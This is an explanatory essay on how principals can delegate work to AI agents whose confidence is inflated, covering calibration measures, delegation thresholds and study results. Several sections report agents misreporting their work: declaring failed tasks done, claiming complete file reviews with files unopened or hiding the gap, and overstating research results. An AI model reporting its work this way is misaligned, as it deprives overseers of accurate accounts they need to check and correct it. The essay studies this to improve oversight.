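# Designing delegation and oversight for AI agents that overrate their own abilities

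## What does it mean to overrate oneself and still tell easy tasks from hard ones?

In delegation, one party hands a task to another and bears the consequences. Economists call the party that hands over the task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Shareholders who leave investment decisions to a chief executive are principals. So is a firm that leaves software repairs to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. The principal rarely knows beforehand whether the agent will succeed. It can easily ask the agent, but both human and AI agents tend to overrate their chances. Psychologists and economists have documented this in managers for decades, and researchers have more recently found it in AI agents. The agent's answers can still be useful if it is more confident about the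 tasks it will complete than about the ones it will fail. How the principal should choose tasks, place checks and divide losses depends a good deal on how far this is true.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has to fix an error in a login service. Before handing the repair to a coding agent, she asks for the chance of success, and the agent estimates 72%. A second agent, which monitors the work, estimates 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%, but the patch fails.

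This one failure doesn't show that the agents overrate their work. Even if 72% is exactly the right figure, about 28 of every 100 such repairs will fail. Only a record of many tasks can show overrating, which comes in several kinds that researchers studying people took some time to separate.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the psychological literature on overconfidence by what each study measured. Overestimation, often called optimism, means overrating one's own performance or chance of success, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against others, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that one's information is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people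 for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the right number less than half the time.

People can overestimate their own performance and still tell easy tasks from hard ones. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each, some easy and some hard. After the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores, guessing 1.50 on average when the true average was 0.71. After the easy ones, they guessed slightly too low, 8.64 against a true average of 8.86. They could still easily tell the two kinds of quiz apart. Moore and Healy can explain these errors without assuming vanity, because people have only a rough sense of how they did and their estimate falls between what they expected beforehand and what they sensed during the quiz. When a quiz is harder than expected, that estimate is too high.

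The size of an AI agent's overestimate may also depend on how hard the test was. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) used software repairs that the models could mostly complete, and found that some models understated their chances of success.

Overprecision works differently, as *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting* (Gervais, Heaton and Odean, 2011) shows with a model. A manager must decide whether to take on a risky project that succeeds with probability φ. The manager gets a private signal, good or bad, which reflects the project's true quality with probability a and is otherwise noise, but the manager believes this probability is a + b. After a good signal, the true chance of success is φ + a(1 − φ), but the manager thinks it is φ + (a + b)(1 − φ). After a bad signal, the true chance is (1 − a)φ, but the manager thinks it is (1 − a − b)φ.

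Suppose φ is 0.4, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2. After good news, the true chance is 58%, but the manager believes it is 70%. After bad news, the true chance is 28%, but the manager believes it is 20%. In this model good signals arrive 40% of the time, so the manager's beliefs average 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which matches the true average. An overprecise manager can therefore misjudge the odds of every project without being biased on average.

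In *Confidence and Organizations*, Espitia (2026) assumes this separation by having the employer and employee agree on how often each situation and each signal occurs, and disagree only on how much a signal should change one's beliefs.

The evidence on AI agents mostly concerns overestimation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measures it by subtracting the true success rate from the predicted one, as do Kaddour and colleagues. Studies of chief executives measure overestimation less directly. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) models an executive who inflates the expected return on investment by some percentage. It identifies such executives from their personal portfolios, since someone who holds stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in presumably expects the share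 price to keep rising. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) uses the same options measure and one based on press coverage.

Gervais and colleagues study overprecision, as does Espitia, so their conclusions about pay and hiring do not automatically apply to an AI agent whose confidence is too high on easy and hard tasks alike. Overplacement seems to matter most when several agents compete for one task, but even in that setting Fradkin and Krishnan ask each model about its own chances rather than its rank.

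Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, calls an agent "optimistic" if she expects higher output than is warranted and "overconfident" if she overrates her influence on it. A salesman who overestimates demand is optimistic, while one who overestimates how many customers extra calls will win is overconfident. The difference matters for contracts meant to motivate effort.

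Most studies also ask for confidence item by item, and Moore and Healy object that this mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer and right 70% of the time overestimates her score and is also too sure of each answer. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) classifies this format as a test of overprecision. The objection is strongest when a question has two possible answers, so that confidence cannot sensibly fall below 50%. An AI agent that forecasts its own success can use the whole scale from 0 to 100%, and the two errors differ at the low end, where overprecision makes forecasts too low and overestimation makes them too high.

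### Measuring the two properties

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent 100 repairs, asks for its confidence before each one, and then checks which repairs worked. The agent uses only three levels of confidence. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 30 points |
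| 65% | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% | 45 points |
| All tasks (mean 81.5%) | 100 | 53 | 47 | 53% | 28.5 points |

Bias is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one, here 81.5 − 53 = 28.5 percentage points. Like the students, the agent overrates itself most on the hardest tasks but can still tell to some extent which tasks are hard, since its success rate falls from 80% to 20% as its confidence falls.

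Discrimination is the name for that second ability: giving higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one success and one failure at random, and ask how likely it is that the success had the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it as

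AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where, in the present case, p⁺ is the confidence on a randomly chosen success and p⁻ the confidence on a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The 53 successes and 47 failures make 2,491 pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 1,608 of them, the failure did in 258, and 625 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,608 + 312.5) / 2,491, or about 0.77. The treatment of ties matters for an agent that often reports round numbers, and counting only the outright wins would give 0.65. An AUROC of 0.77 is generous compared with the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, where estimates made before or after the work scored between 0.51 and 0.64.

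Expected calibration error (ECE) is another common measure in the literature. It groups tasks into bins by stated confidence, then averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. For the firm's agent, this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.285. The ECE equals the bias here only because every gap has the same sign. If an agent is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps offset each other in the bias but not in the ECE.

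The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and the firm's agent scores 0.284. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people classifying blood cells, uses a standard method to split this score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often success occurs. Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and actual success rates, so despite its name, a higher value is worse. Resolution measures how far the success rates at each stated probability spread around the overall rate. It is subtracted, so a higher value improves the score. For the table, uncertainty (0.249) plus reliability (0.097) minus resolution (0.062) gives 0.284.

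It helps to hold the 100 tasks and their outcomes fixed and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence on the three groups | Bias | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80%, 65% (as stated) | 28.5 points | 0.285 | 0.77 | 0.284 |
| 95%, 50%, 5% (overprecise) | 1.5 points | 0.105 | 0.77 | 0.203 |
| 80%, 50%, 20% (actual rates) | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.187 |
| 81.5% on every task | 28.5 points | 0.285 | 0.50 | 0.330 |
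| 53% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.249 |

An agent that succeeds on 53% of its tasks and gives 53% as its confidence every time has no bias and perfect calibration, but its estimates are useless for choosing among tasks. Conversely, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a firm can still use an agent with poor calibration and good discrimination by accepting the more confident half of its work and sending the rest to human reviewers, because this depends only on how the agent ranks its work by confidence.

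An agent's confidence can be useful even when its Brier score is poor. Taken at face value, the agent's confidence scores worse (0.284) than assuming 53% for every task (0.249). Fradkin and Krishnan found that four of their six models also scored worse than a similar benchmark. But correcting the agent's numbers while keeping its ranking of the tasks gives a much better score than assuming 53%.

### What a firm can repair with records

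The firm recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each level with the past success rate at that level, so it reads 95% as 80%, 80% as 50%, and 65% as 20%. The average forecast falls to 53%, the bias disappears, and the Brier score drops to 0.187.

The AUROC stays at 0.77 because it depends only on which of two tasks has the higher number, and the relabelling doesn't change that order. *proxymate* (2026) proves that if a function h is strictly increasing, then h(S₁) > h(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀, so the share of correctly ordered pairs cannot change. In the firm's case, 8 of the 40 tasks marked 95% will fail. If they are relabelled as 80%, the firm can expect about 8 failures but still can't identify which tasks will fail.

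Relabelling does not always leave the AUROC unchanged, but the exceptions help little. If the firm merged the 80% and 65% levels, the new ties would lower the AUROC to 0.72. If the 65% tasks had succeeded more often than the 80% tasks, relabelling would have swapped their order and raised the AUROC. Neither change would help the firm distinguish between two tasks with the same stated confidence. It would need some other information about them to do that. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that recalibration methods that use additional features can change the ranking. For example, if all eight failures in the top group involved the payment system and the firm had recorded this, it could split the group in two.

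This distinction helps in judging proposed cures for overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced their confidence, but one model's confidence fell about as much on good patches as on bad ones. Relabelling the ordinary estimates with lower numbers would have achieved more.

All of this assumes that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. The strict version is exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future tasks together would not change the odds. The firm can rely on a weaker assumption, that tasks at each stated level will keep succeeding at the recorded rate, even if the mix of levels changes. Suppose next month brings 10 tasks at 95%, 30 at 80% and 60 at 65%, with the old success rates. The relabelled forecasts average 35%, and 35 tasks succeed. But the new mix alone raises the bias in the raw numbers to 37.5 points and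 lowers the AUROC to 0.72.

Both figures therefore depend on the set of tasks, and so do comparisons between agents. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 comparisons in which one scoring method ranked cases better than another within every task. Pooling the tasks reversed the order in 66 of them. Putting the scores on a common scale within each task removed all 66 reversals.

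Recalibration fails when the success rates change. A firm that is pleased with the 80% group may start sending larger repairs, and the agent may still state 95% for them. A software vendor may also replace the underlying model, leaving the firm with a record of the old one. This problem hardly arises with a manager who stays in the same job. Small records are also imprecise, since six successes in 30 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 37%. If the record leads the firm to stop delegating tasks for which the agent states 65%, the firm gets no new evidence on whether the agent still succeeds at 20% of them, unless it keeps sending a few as a test.

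## How far do AI agents overrate their own work?

Researchers measure this in two ways. Some ask an agent to estimate its chance of success on many tasks and compare the estimates with the results, which gives its bias and AUROC. Others check whether the agent did the work it reports in its final message. An agent can make good forecasts and write misleading reports, or the reverse. Most of the evidence on the newest models concerns reports.

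### Forecasts of success

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on language models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing a task it had said it could solve would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before they answer, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before giving its forecast.

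Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most also gave somewhat higher chances of success to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed, so their AUROC was above 0.5.

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row and could decline any of them. Accepting an offer earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed any, while declining earned nothing. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see all its earlier offers, decisions and results. The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the offers were solvable. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even on average,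 and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. The experiment left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. Those are probably the hardest to judge, so the results may overstate how well the models can tell which tasks they can solve.

Every model's average forecast stayed above 50% through all nine offers, but the models acted on their forecasts differently. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, yet by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROC improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not improve at all.

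A model can earn more without getting better at telling good tasks from bad ones. If the firm's agent from the earlier table earns $1 for every success and loses $1 for every failure, accepting all 100 repairs brings in 53 − 47 = $6. Declining the 30 repairs it rated 65% likely to succeed, of which only 6 do, raises this to 47 − 23 = $24. Only the cut-off has changed, while the ranking and the AUROC of 0.77 stay the same. An agent that trusted its own estimates would not decline these repairs, since 65% is well above the 50% break-even point.

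In the contract experiment, the average profit per offer is ½(s − f), where s is the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and f is the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts nearly everything has s and f both close to 1, so it earns almost nothing however well it ranks the tasks. If its ranking is better than chance, f falls faster than s as it becomes choosier. The Sonnet models could already distinguish solvable from unsolvable tasks to some extent on the first contract, and they began to profit from this when they became more cautious.

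### What "approximately rational" means

Barkan and colleagues describe the decisions of all the models as approximately rational given their estimates. They first checked whether each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some cut-off and declined them below it, allowing the cut-off to vary with the model's profit so far. The best-fitting cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked out what preferences over money would justify those cut-offs. At the cut-off p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

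p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value, or utility, that the model attaches to it. A model that cares only about average profit would use a cut-off of 50%. Suppose that at zero profit the cut-off is 80% instead. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 then gives u(−1) = −4, meaning that a lost dollar weighs four times as much as a dollar gained.

All the models were risk-averse in this sense, though most became less so once they had lost more than $2. Risk aversion partly made up for overestimation. A model that accepts a contract only when its stated confidence is at least 80%, even though a 50% chance of success would be enough, turns down many contracts it would have failed. Barkan and colleagues also use risk aversion to explain why a modest fall in confidence went with a large fall in the number of contracts accepted.

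These checks don't fully justify the word "rational". The models wrote their percentage and their decision on the same line, so the two were unlikely to conflict often. The equation also yields a utility that rises with profit for any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100%, so that part of the test is almost impossible to fail. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion that matters to a principal: the models lost money mostly because their percentages were too high, not because they ignored them.

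### Forecasts during the work

The third experiment tested whether agents forecast their success better once they have started a task and seen what it involves. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that an agent has to fix by reading and editing code. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting the repair. The researchers told them they would be judged on these estimates, not on the repairs.

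All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, then slowly caught up on the ones they would fail. Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to tell the two apart when they reflected on the submitted repair. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the one after the first step. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without. Seeing more of a task therefore does not reliably improve an agent's forecast. Kaddour and colleagues also found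 this when they compared estimates made before, during and after the work.

### Claims that the work is finished

Checking a single task can disprove an agent's claim that the task is done, but not its forecast of an 80% chance of success. An agent with accurate probabilities will still make some false claims of completion if it reports success whenever success is more likely than not. An agent may also claim success out of habit, even when its own notes suggest it failed.

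Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, found signs of a habit of claiming success after failing. They ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. It fully completed 290 tasks and failed 71, and 64 of the failures ended with a claim of success. The agent could have reported failure at any time but never did in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then declared the task done. Remarks about being stuck or changing approach appeared in 83% of the failed runs but also in 45% of the successful ones, so they do not prove that the agent had recognised its failure.

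The rate of false claims in this experiment depends heavily on the denominator. The agent falsely claimed success in 64 runs, which is 90% of its failures, 19% of its 331 success claims and 18% of all 361 runs. A principal deciding whether to believe a claim should look at the 19%. But even that figure is of little use for judging how informative the claim is, because the agent claimed success almost equally often whether it had succeeded (92%) or failed (90%). Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the claim has an AUROC of about 0.51.

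Computer-aided design allows especially exact checks because software can measure a finished part against its specification. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave 13 written specifications for mechanical parts to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model tried each part three times, for 156 attempts in total. When the models had to write the design code in one go, they claimed completion 153 times, and 98 of those claims were correct. In 33 of the 55 false claims, the code produced no valid solid, an error that a user would notice at once. The other 22 were what Rodrigues and colleagues call silent failures, in which the part looked fine but had an error such as a hole in the wrong place.

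The researchers then let the models revise their designs and see the measured dimensions, though not the pass marks. They also required each model to see measurements of its final design before it could claim completion. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156. There were 14 silent failures when models had the same measurements without that requirement, and so could change a design and declare it finished in the same step. One specification, for an L-shaped bracket, had two reasonable readings and inflated all these counts. Without it, there were 16 silent failures out of 144 for designs made in one go and 2 out of 144 for measured ones.

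In one of the five remaining failures, the agent's claim about its work differed widely from the probability it gave. DeepSeek designed a bushing, a sleeve with a hole that should have run through its full 30 mm length, but the hole stopped at 15 mm. In its final message, DeepSeek noted that the hole was half the required length, yet reported the part as done and gave a confidence of 60%.

Robot control has produced better results. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to steer a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks, three times each, and a hidden checker judged the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success on 3 of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran in two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. It claimed success on 13 of 38 failures in one and 11 of 41 in the other. Astra ran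 out of time or tool calls before giving a verdict on 3 of its failures, and Opus did so on 11 and 18 in its two harnesses respectively, so these attempts shouldn't be counted as admissions of failure.

The counts from these three studies make it possible to compare how much a completion claim was worth.

| Agents and tasks | Claimed success when they succeeded | Claimed success when they failed | Share of success claims that were right |
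|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-plus, desktop tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | 267 of 290 (92%) | 64 of 71 (90%) | 81% |
| Four models, parts designed in one go (Rodrigues and colleagues) | 98 of 100 (98%) | 55 of 56 (98%) | 64% |
| Same models, required to see final measurements | 121 of 121 (100%) | 5 of 35 (14%) | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, robot tasks (Lyu and colleagues) | 54 of 55 (98%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 95% |
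| Claude Opus 5, robot tasks, reference harness | 36 of 37 (97%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, robot tasks, Claude Code | 30 of 34 (88%) | 11 of 41 (27%) | 73% |

The desktop agent's claims were right more often than Opus 5's, but only because it succeeded more often. Opus 5's claims distinguished successes from failures much better. The rows differ in tasks and harnesses as well as models, so they can't be used to rank the models. The two design rows, however, use the same models and parts, and they suggest that how a principal sets up the work can matter as much as the choice of model.

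Websites can also mislead an agent. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on seven websites, each once on the normal site and once on an altered version. An altered page might display "Saved" although the server had saved nothing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. The six agents tested read pages as text and used Claude, GPT and Gemini models from before the summer of 2026. Among the altered runs that an agent declared finished, the share that had failed ranged from 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for GPT-5.4-mini.

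Four of the six agents declared practically every run finished, so for them these percentages are close to their overall failure rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was more selective, passing about 45% of the altered runs it declared finished, compared with 32% of all its altered runs. An agent that declares a run finished is also not always claiming success. The researchers designed the alterations to cause trouble, so the rates on ordinary websites are likely to differ. The alterations were fair, though, since they lowered human participants' pass rate on a first attempt by 10 percentage points, compared with 18 to 28 points for the six agents.

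### Reports of work that the agent did not do

The false claims so far have concerned results, but an agent can also misreport its actions, even when the result is good. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done it. The files in each set were short enough together for the model to take in at once. The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file.

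The study covered twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in 1,140 runs. In 774 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of these incomplete reviews (53%), the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. It did not mention the gap in 213 (28%) and admitted it in 152 (20%). Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed completeness in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 66%, so counting only explicit claims would make it look far more candid than it was.

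Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but they had warned the user. False reports are probably less common in everyday use than in the study, because the researchers chose large, scattered collections of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem.

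*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. It checked 435 work reports against records of what the agents had done and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. A long report counts as unfaithful even if only one claim in it is. "Unfaithful" also covers claims that go beyond the agent's evidence but might still be true, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the work had failed.

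Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer objected. About 69% of them overstated success. In a typical case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Fixing such a problem took the developer 4.3 more messages on average, and took the agent about 13 minutes. These cases can't be used to estimate how often false reports occur, since they include only the ones that developers caught.

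Research is harder to check than a database repair. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training AI models, then compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that the agents had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, but the agents' write-ups overstated the results. The experiment covered a single research problem, so it cannot give a rate of overstatement. It does show that agents can overstate their results in work where a principal may have to repeat expensive experiments to find out what they achieved.

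The cause of these false reports is not settled. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task when the grader cannot see what they did. They note that OpenAI tried to correct false claims from an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. If Smyth and colleagues are right, lowering an agent's stated probabilities would not stop its false reports.

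### Do more capable models judge themselves better?

In Barkan and colleagues' coding forecasts, more capable Claude models had less bias and tended to have a higher AUROC, although most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. More capable models also tended to learn more from the nine contracts, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

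A falling bias does not necessarily mean better self-knowledge. The one-go design attempts of Rodrigues and colleagues make this plain.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Bias | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 36% | 63 points | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 46% | 47 points | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 85% | 15 points | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.93 |

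The models are about equally confident, so their biases differ almost entirely because their success rates differ. Qwen has a much smaller bias than DeepSeek but ranks its attempts no better. On harder parts, Qwen would succeed less often and its bias would presumably grow again. Sonnet 4.6 ranks its attempts well, but it failed only 4 of 39, which is too few to measure precisely how well.

In the file reviews, more capable Claude models opened every file more often. But among incomplete reviews, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports in either the Claude or the GPT family. Claude Opus 5 concealed or denied the gap in 59% of its incomplete reviews, while the more capable Fable 5 did so in 75%. The robot tests suggest that capability does help, since GPT-6 Astra both succeeded most often and reported its failures most reliably. However, Astra ran in a different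 harness from Opus 5, and 20 failures is a small sample.

These tests of GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5 models recorded claims, not probabilities, so they cannot show whether bias or AUROC has improved since 2025. Training could change both. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts each task several times and the results are used to train the confidence it states at each step. Weak agents' confidence became a reliable early signal of the final outcome across the environments tested. This improvement goes beyond recalibration and suggests that how well today's agents distinguish success from failure depends partly on what developers have chosen to train.

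Some models underrate themselves. Fradkin and Krishnan's underconfident models are the clearest example, but even agents that often overclaim sometimes undersell good work. Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent never claimed success on 23 of the tasks it completed. When Rodrigues and colleagues had one model act as planner, designer and checker in turn, the checker held back 11 correct parts. In the robot tests, models rarely reported failure explicitly after succeeding. Astra did so once in 55 successes and Opus 5 once in 71. A principal who marked down every agent's confidence would therefore sometimes not delegate work that the agent could do.

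### Is the discrimination "reasonably good"?

"Better than guessing" is a fairer description of forecasts made before the work starts. Most models that Barkan and colleagues tested met that standard, and the AUROCs that Kaddour and colleagues measured before and after the work were all 0.64 or lower. People may not do better. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues, using trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

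Agents tend to judge their finished work better when they have seen good evidence about it. In the design experiment, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek when the agents were required to look at final measurements. Qwen's fell to 0.50 because it stated full confidence whether the part was right or wrong. A principal therefore still has to test each model in the job it will do.

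An agent's own report may not be the best signal of whether it succeeded. In the desktop tests of Kumar and colleagues, the amount of text the agent had produced by the end of a run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.80, because failing runs tend to be longer. The agent's completion claims in the same runs were almost useless for this. Still, the contract experiment shows that even a weak ability to tell likely successes from likely failures can be worth money when an agent declines enough of the tasks it is least sure about.

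## Which tasks should go to an agent whose confidence is inflated?

How many tasks an agent should decline depends on what its failures cost. Suppose a person can do a task correctly at a cost of c, while a failure by the agent costs w, which is more than c. A success by the agent costs nothing. If the agent's true chance of success is p, delegating the task costs (1 − p)w on average, and the principal should delegate when this is less than c. Rearranged, the condition is

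p > 1 − c/w.

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. It is 60% if a failure costs 2.5 times as much as human handling, and 90% if a failure costs ten times as much. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, a failure cost twice as much as declining when both are measured against a success, so the break-even point was 50%.

The cost of a failure, w, should include finding it and redoing the task. A failure that nobody notices for a month usually costs more than a crash, so an agent that claims success regardless of the result needs a higher threshold. The threshold is lower when the person might also fail. If the person succeeds with probability q, human handling costs c + (1 − q)w on average, and the threshold drops from 1 − c/w to q − c/w. With q at 90%, a threshold of 60% becomes 50%.

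The threshold applies to the true chance of success, but the principal sees only the stated one. If the agent adds a constant b to every estimate, the principal should add b to the threshold and delegate when the stated confidence exceeds 1 − c/w + b. For example, if the threshold is 60% and the agent always overstates its chances by 20 points, the principal should delegate only when the agent states more than 80%. A constant bias does no harm to a principal who knows its size, unless it pushes many estimates so close to 100% that the principal can no longer tell them apart.

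In the earlier table, the bias of the firm's agent grows as its confidence falls. Adding the average bias of 28.5 points to a 60% threshold gives a cut-off of 88.5%, which happens to select the right tasks. But if a failure cost 4 instead of 2.5, the threshold would be 75% and the adjusted cut-off 103.5%. The firm would then delegate nothing, although the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks it marks 95%. Comparing the recorded success rate at each confidence level with the unadjusted threshold is safer.

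### What a good ranking saves

If having a human handle a task costs 1 and a failure costs 2.5, the threshold is 60%. These costs and the table of 100 tasks are invented, and the calculation does not come from a published study. The right-hand column describes a second agent that states each confidence level as often as the first, but succeeds at 59%, 50% and 48% of the tasks at those levels instead of 80%, 50% and 20%.

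| What the firm delegates | Cost with success rates of 80%, 50%, 20% | Cost with success rates of 59%, 50%, 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks marked 95% | 80 | 101 |
| Tasks marked 95% or 80% | 87.5 | 108.5 |
| Everything | 117.5 | 117.5 |

A firm that believes either agent's stated confidence delegates everything, because even the lowest value, 65%, is above the threshold. The 47 failures then cost 117.5, which is more than having humans do all the work. With the original agent, the firm can spend much less by delegating only the tasks marked 95%. It then pays 20 for the eight failures among those tasks and 60 for human work on the rest.

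The second agent has the same overall success rate (53%) and bias (28.5 points) as the first, but its AUROC is about 0.55 instead of 0.77. None of its groups reaches 60%, so the firm should delegate nothing to it, no matter how the firm corrects the agent's stated confidence.

Stated confidence can still be useful when its AUROC is low. If a failure cost 2.2, the threshold would be about 55%, and delegating the second agent's top group would save about 4. Weak discrimination helps most when the threshold is close to the agent's average success rate. The principal should delegate nothing if the threshold is much higher than that rate and everything if it is much lower, whatever confidence the agent states.

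Real agents seem to fall between these two. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agent systems carry out 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence. The agents' AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and were almost unrelated to their accuracy. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.64.

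GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right about equally often (72.8% and 72.5%), but Sonnet 5 had a higher AUROC (0.68 against 0.60). To raise overall accuracy to 76%, a hospital would have to send a clinician 39% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 30% of Sonnet 5's. This assumes that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the audits they receive, which the study did not test.

### Choosing the cut-off

A cut-off that worked on old cases may not work on new ones, because the principal chose it based on results that were partly due to chance. Chatrath and colleagues set each cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on another 375, requiring strong statistical evidence that it met the target. Of the cut-offs that only just met the target on the first set, 46% passed the test. When they aimed five points higher on the first set, 95% passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, used only five confidence levels, and the only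 way to meet the target with this margin was to send every audit to a clinician.

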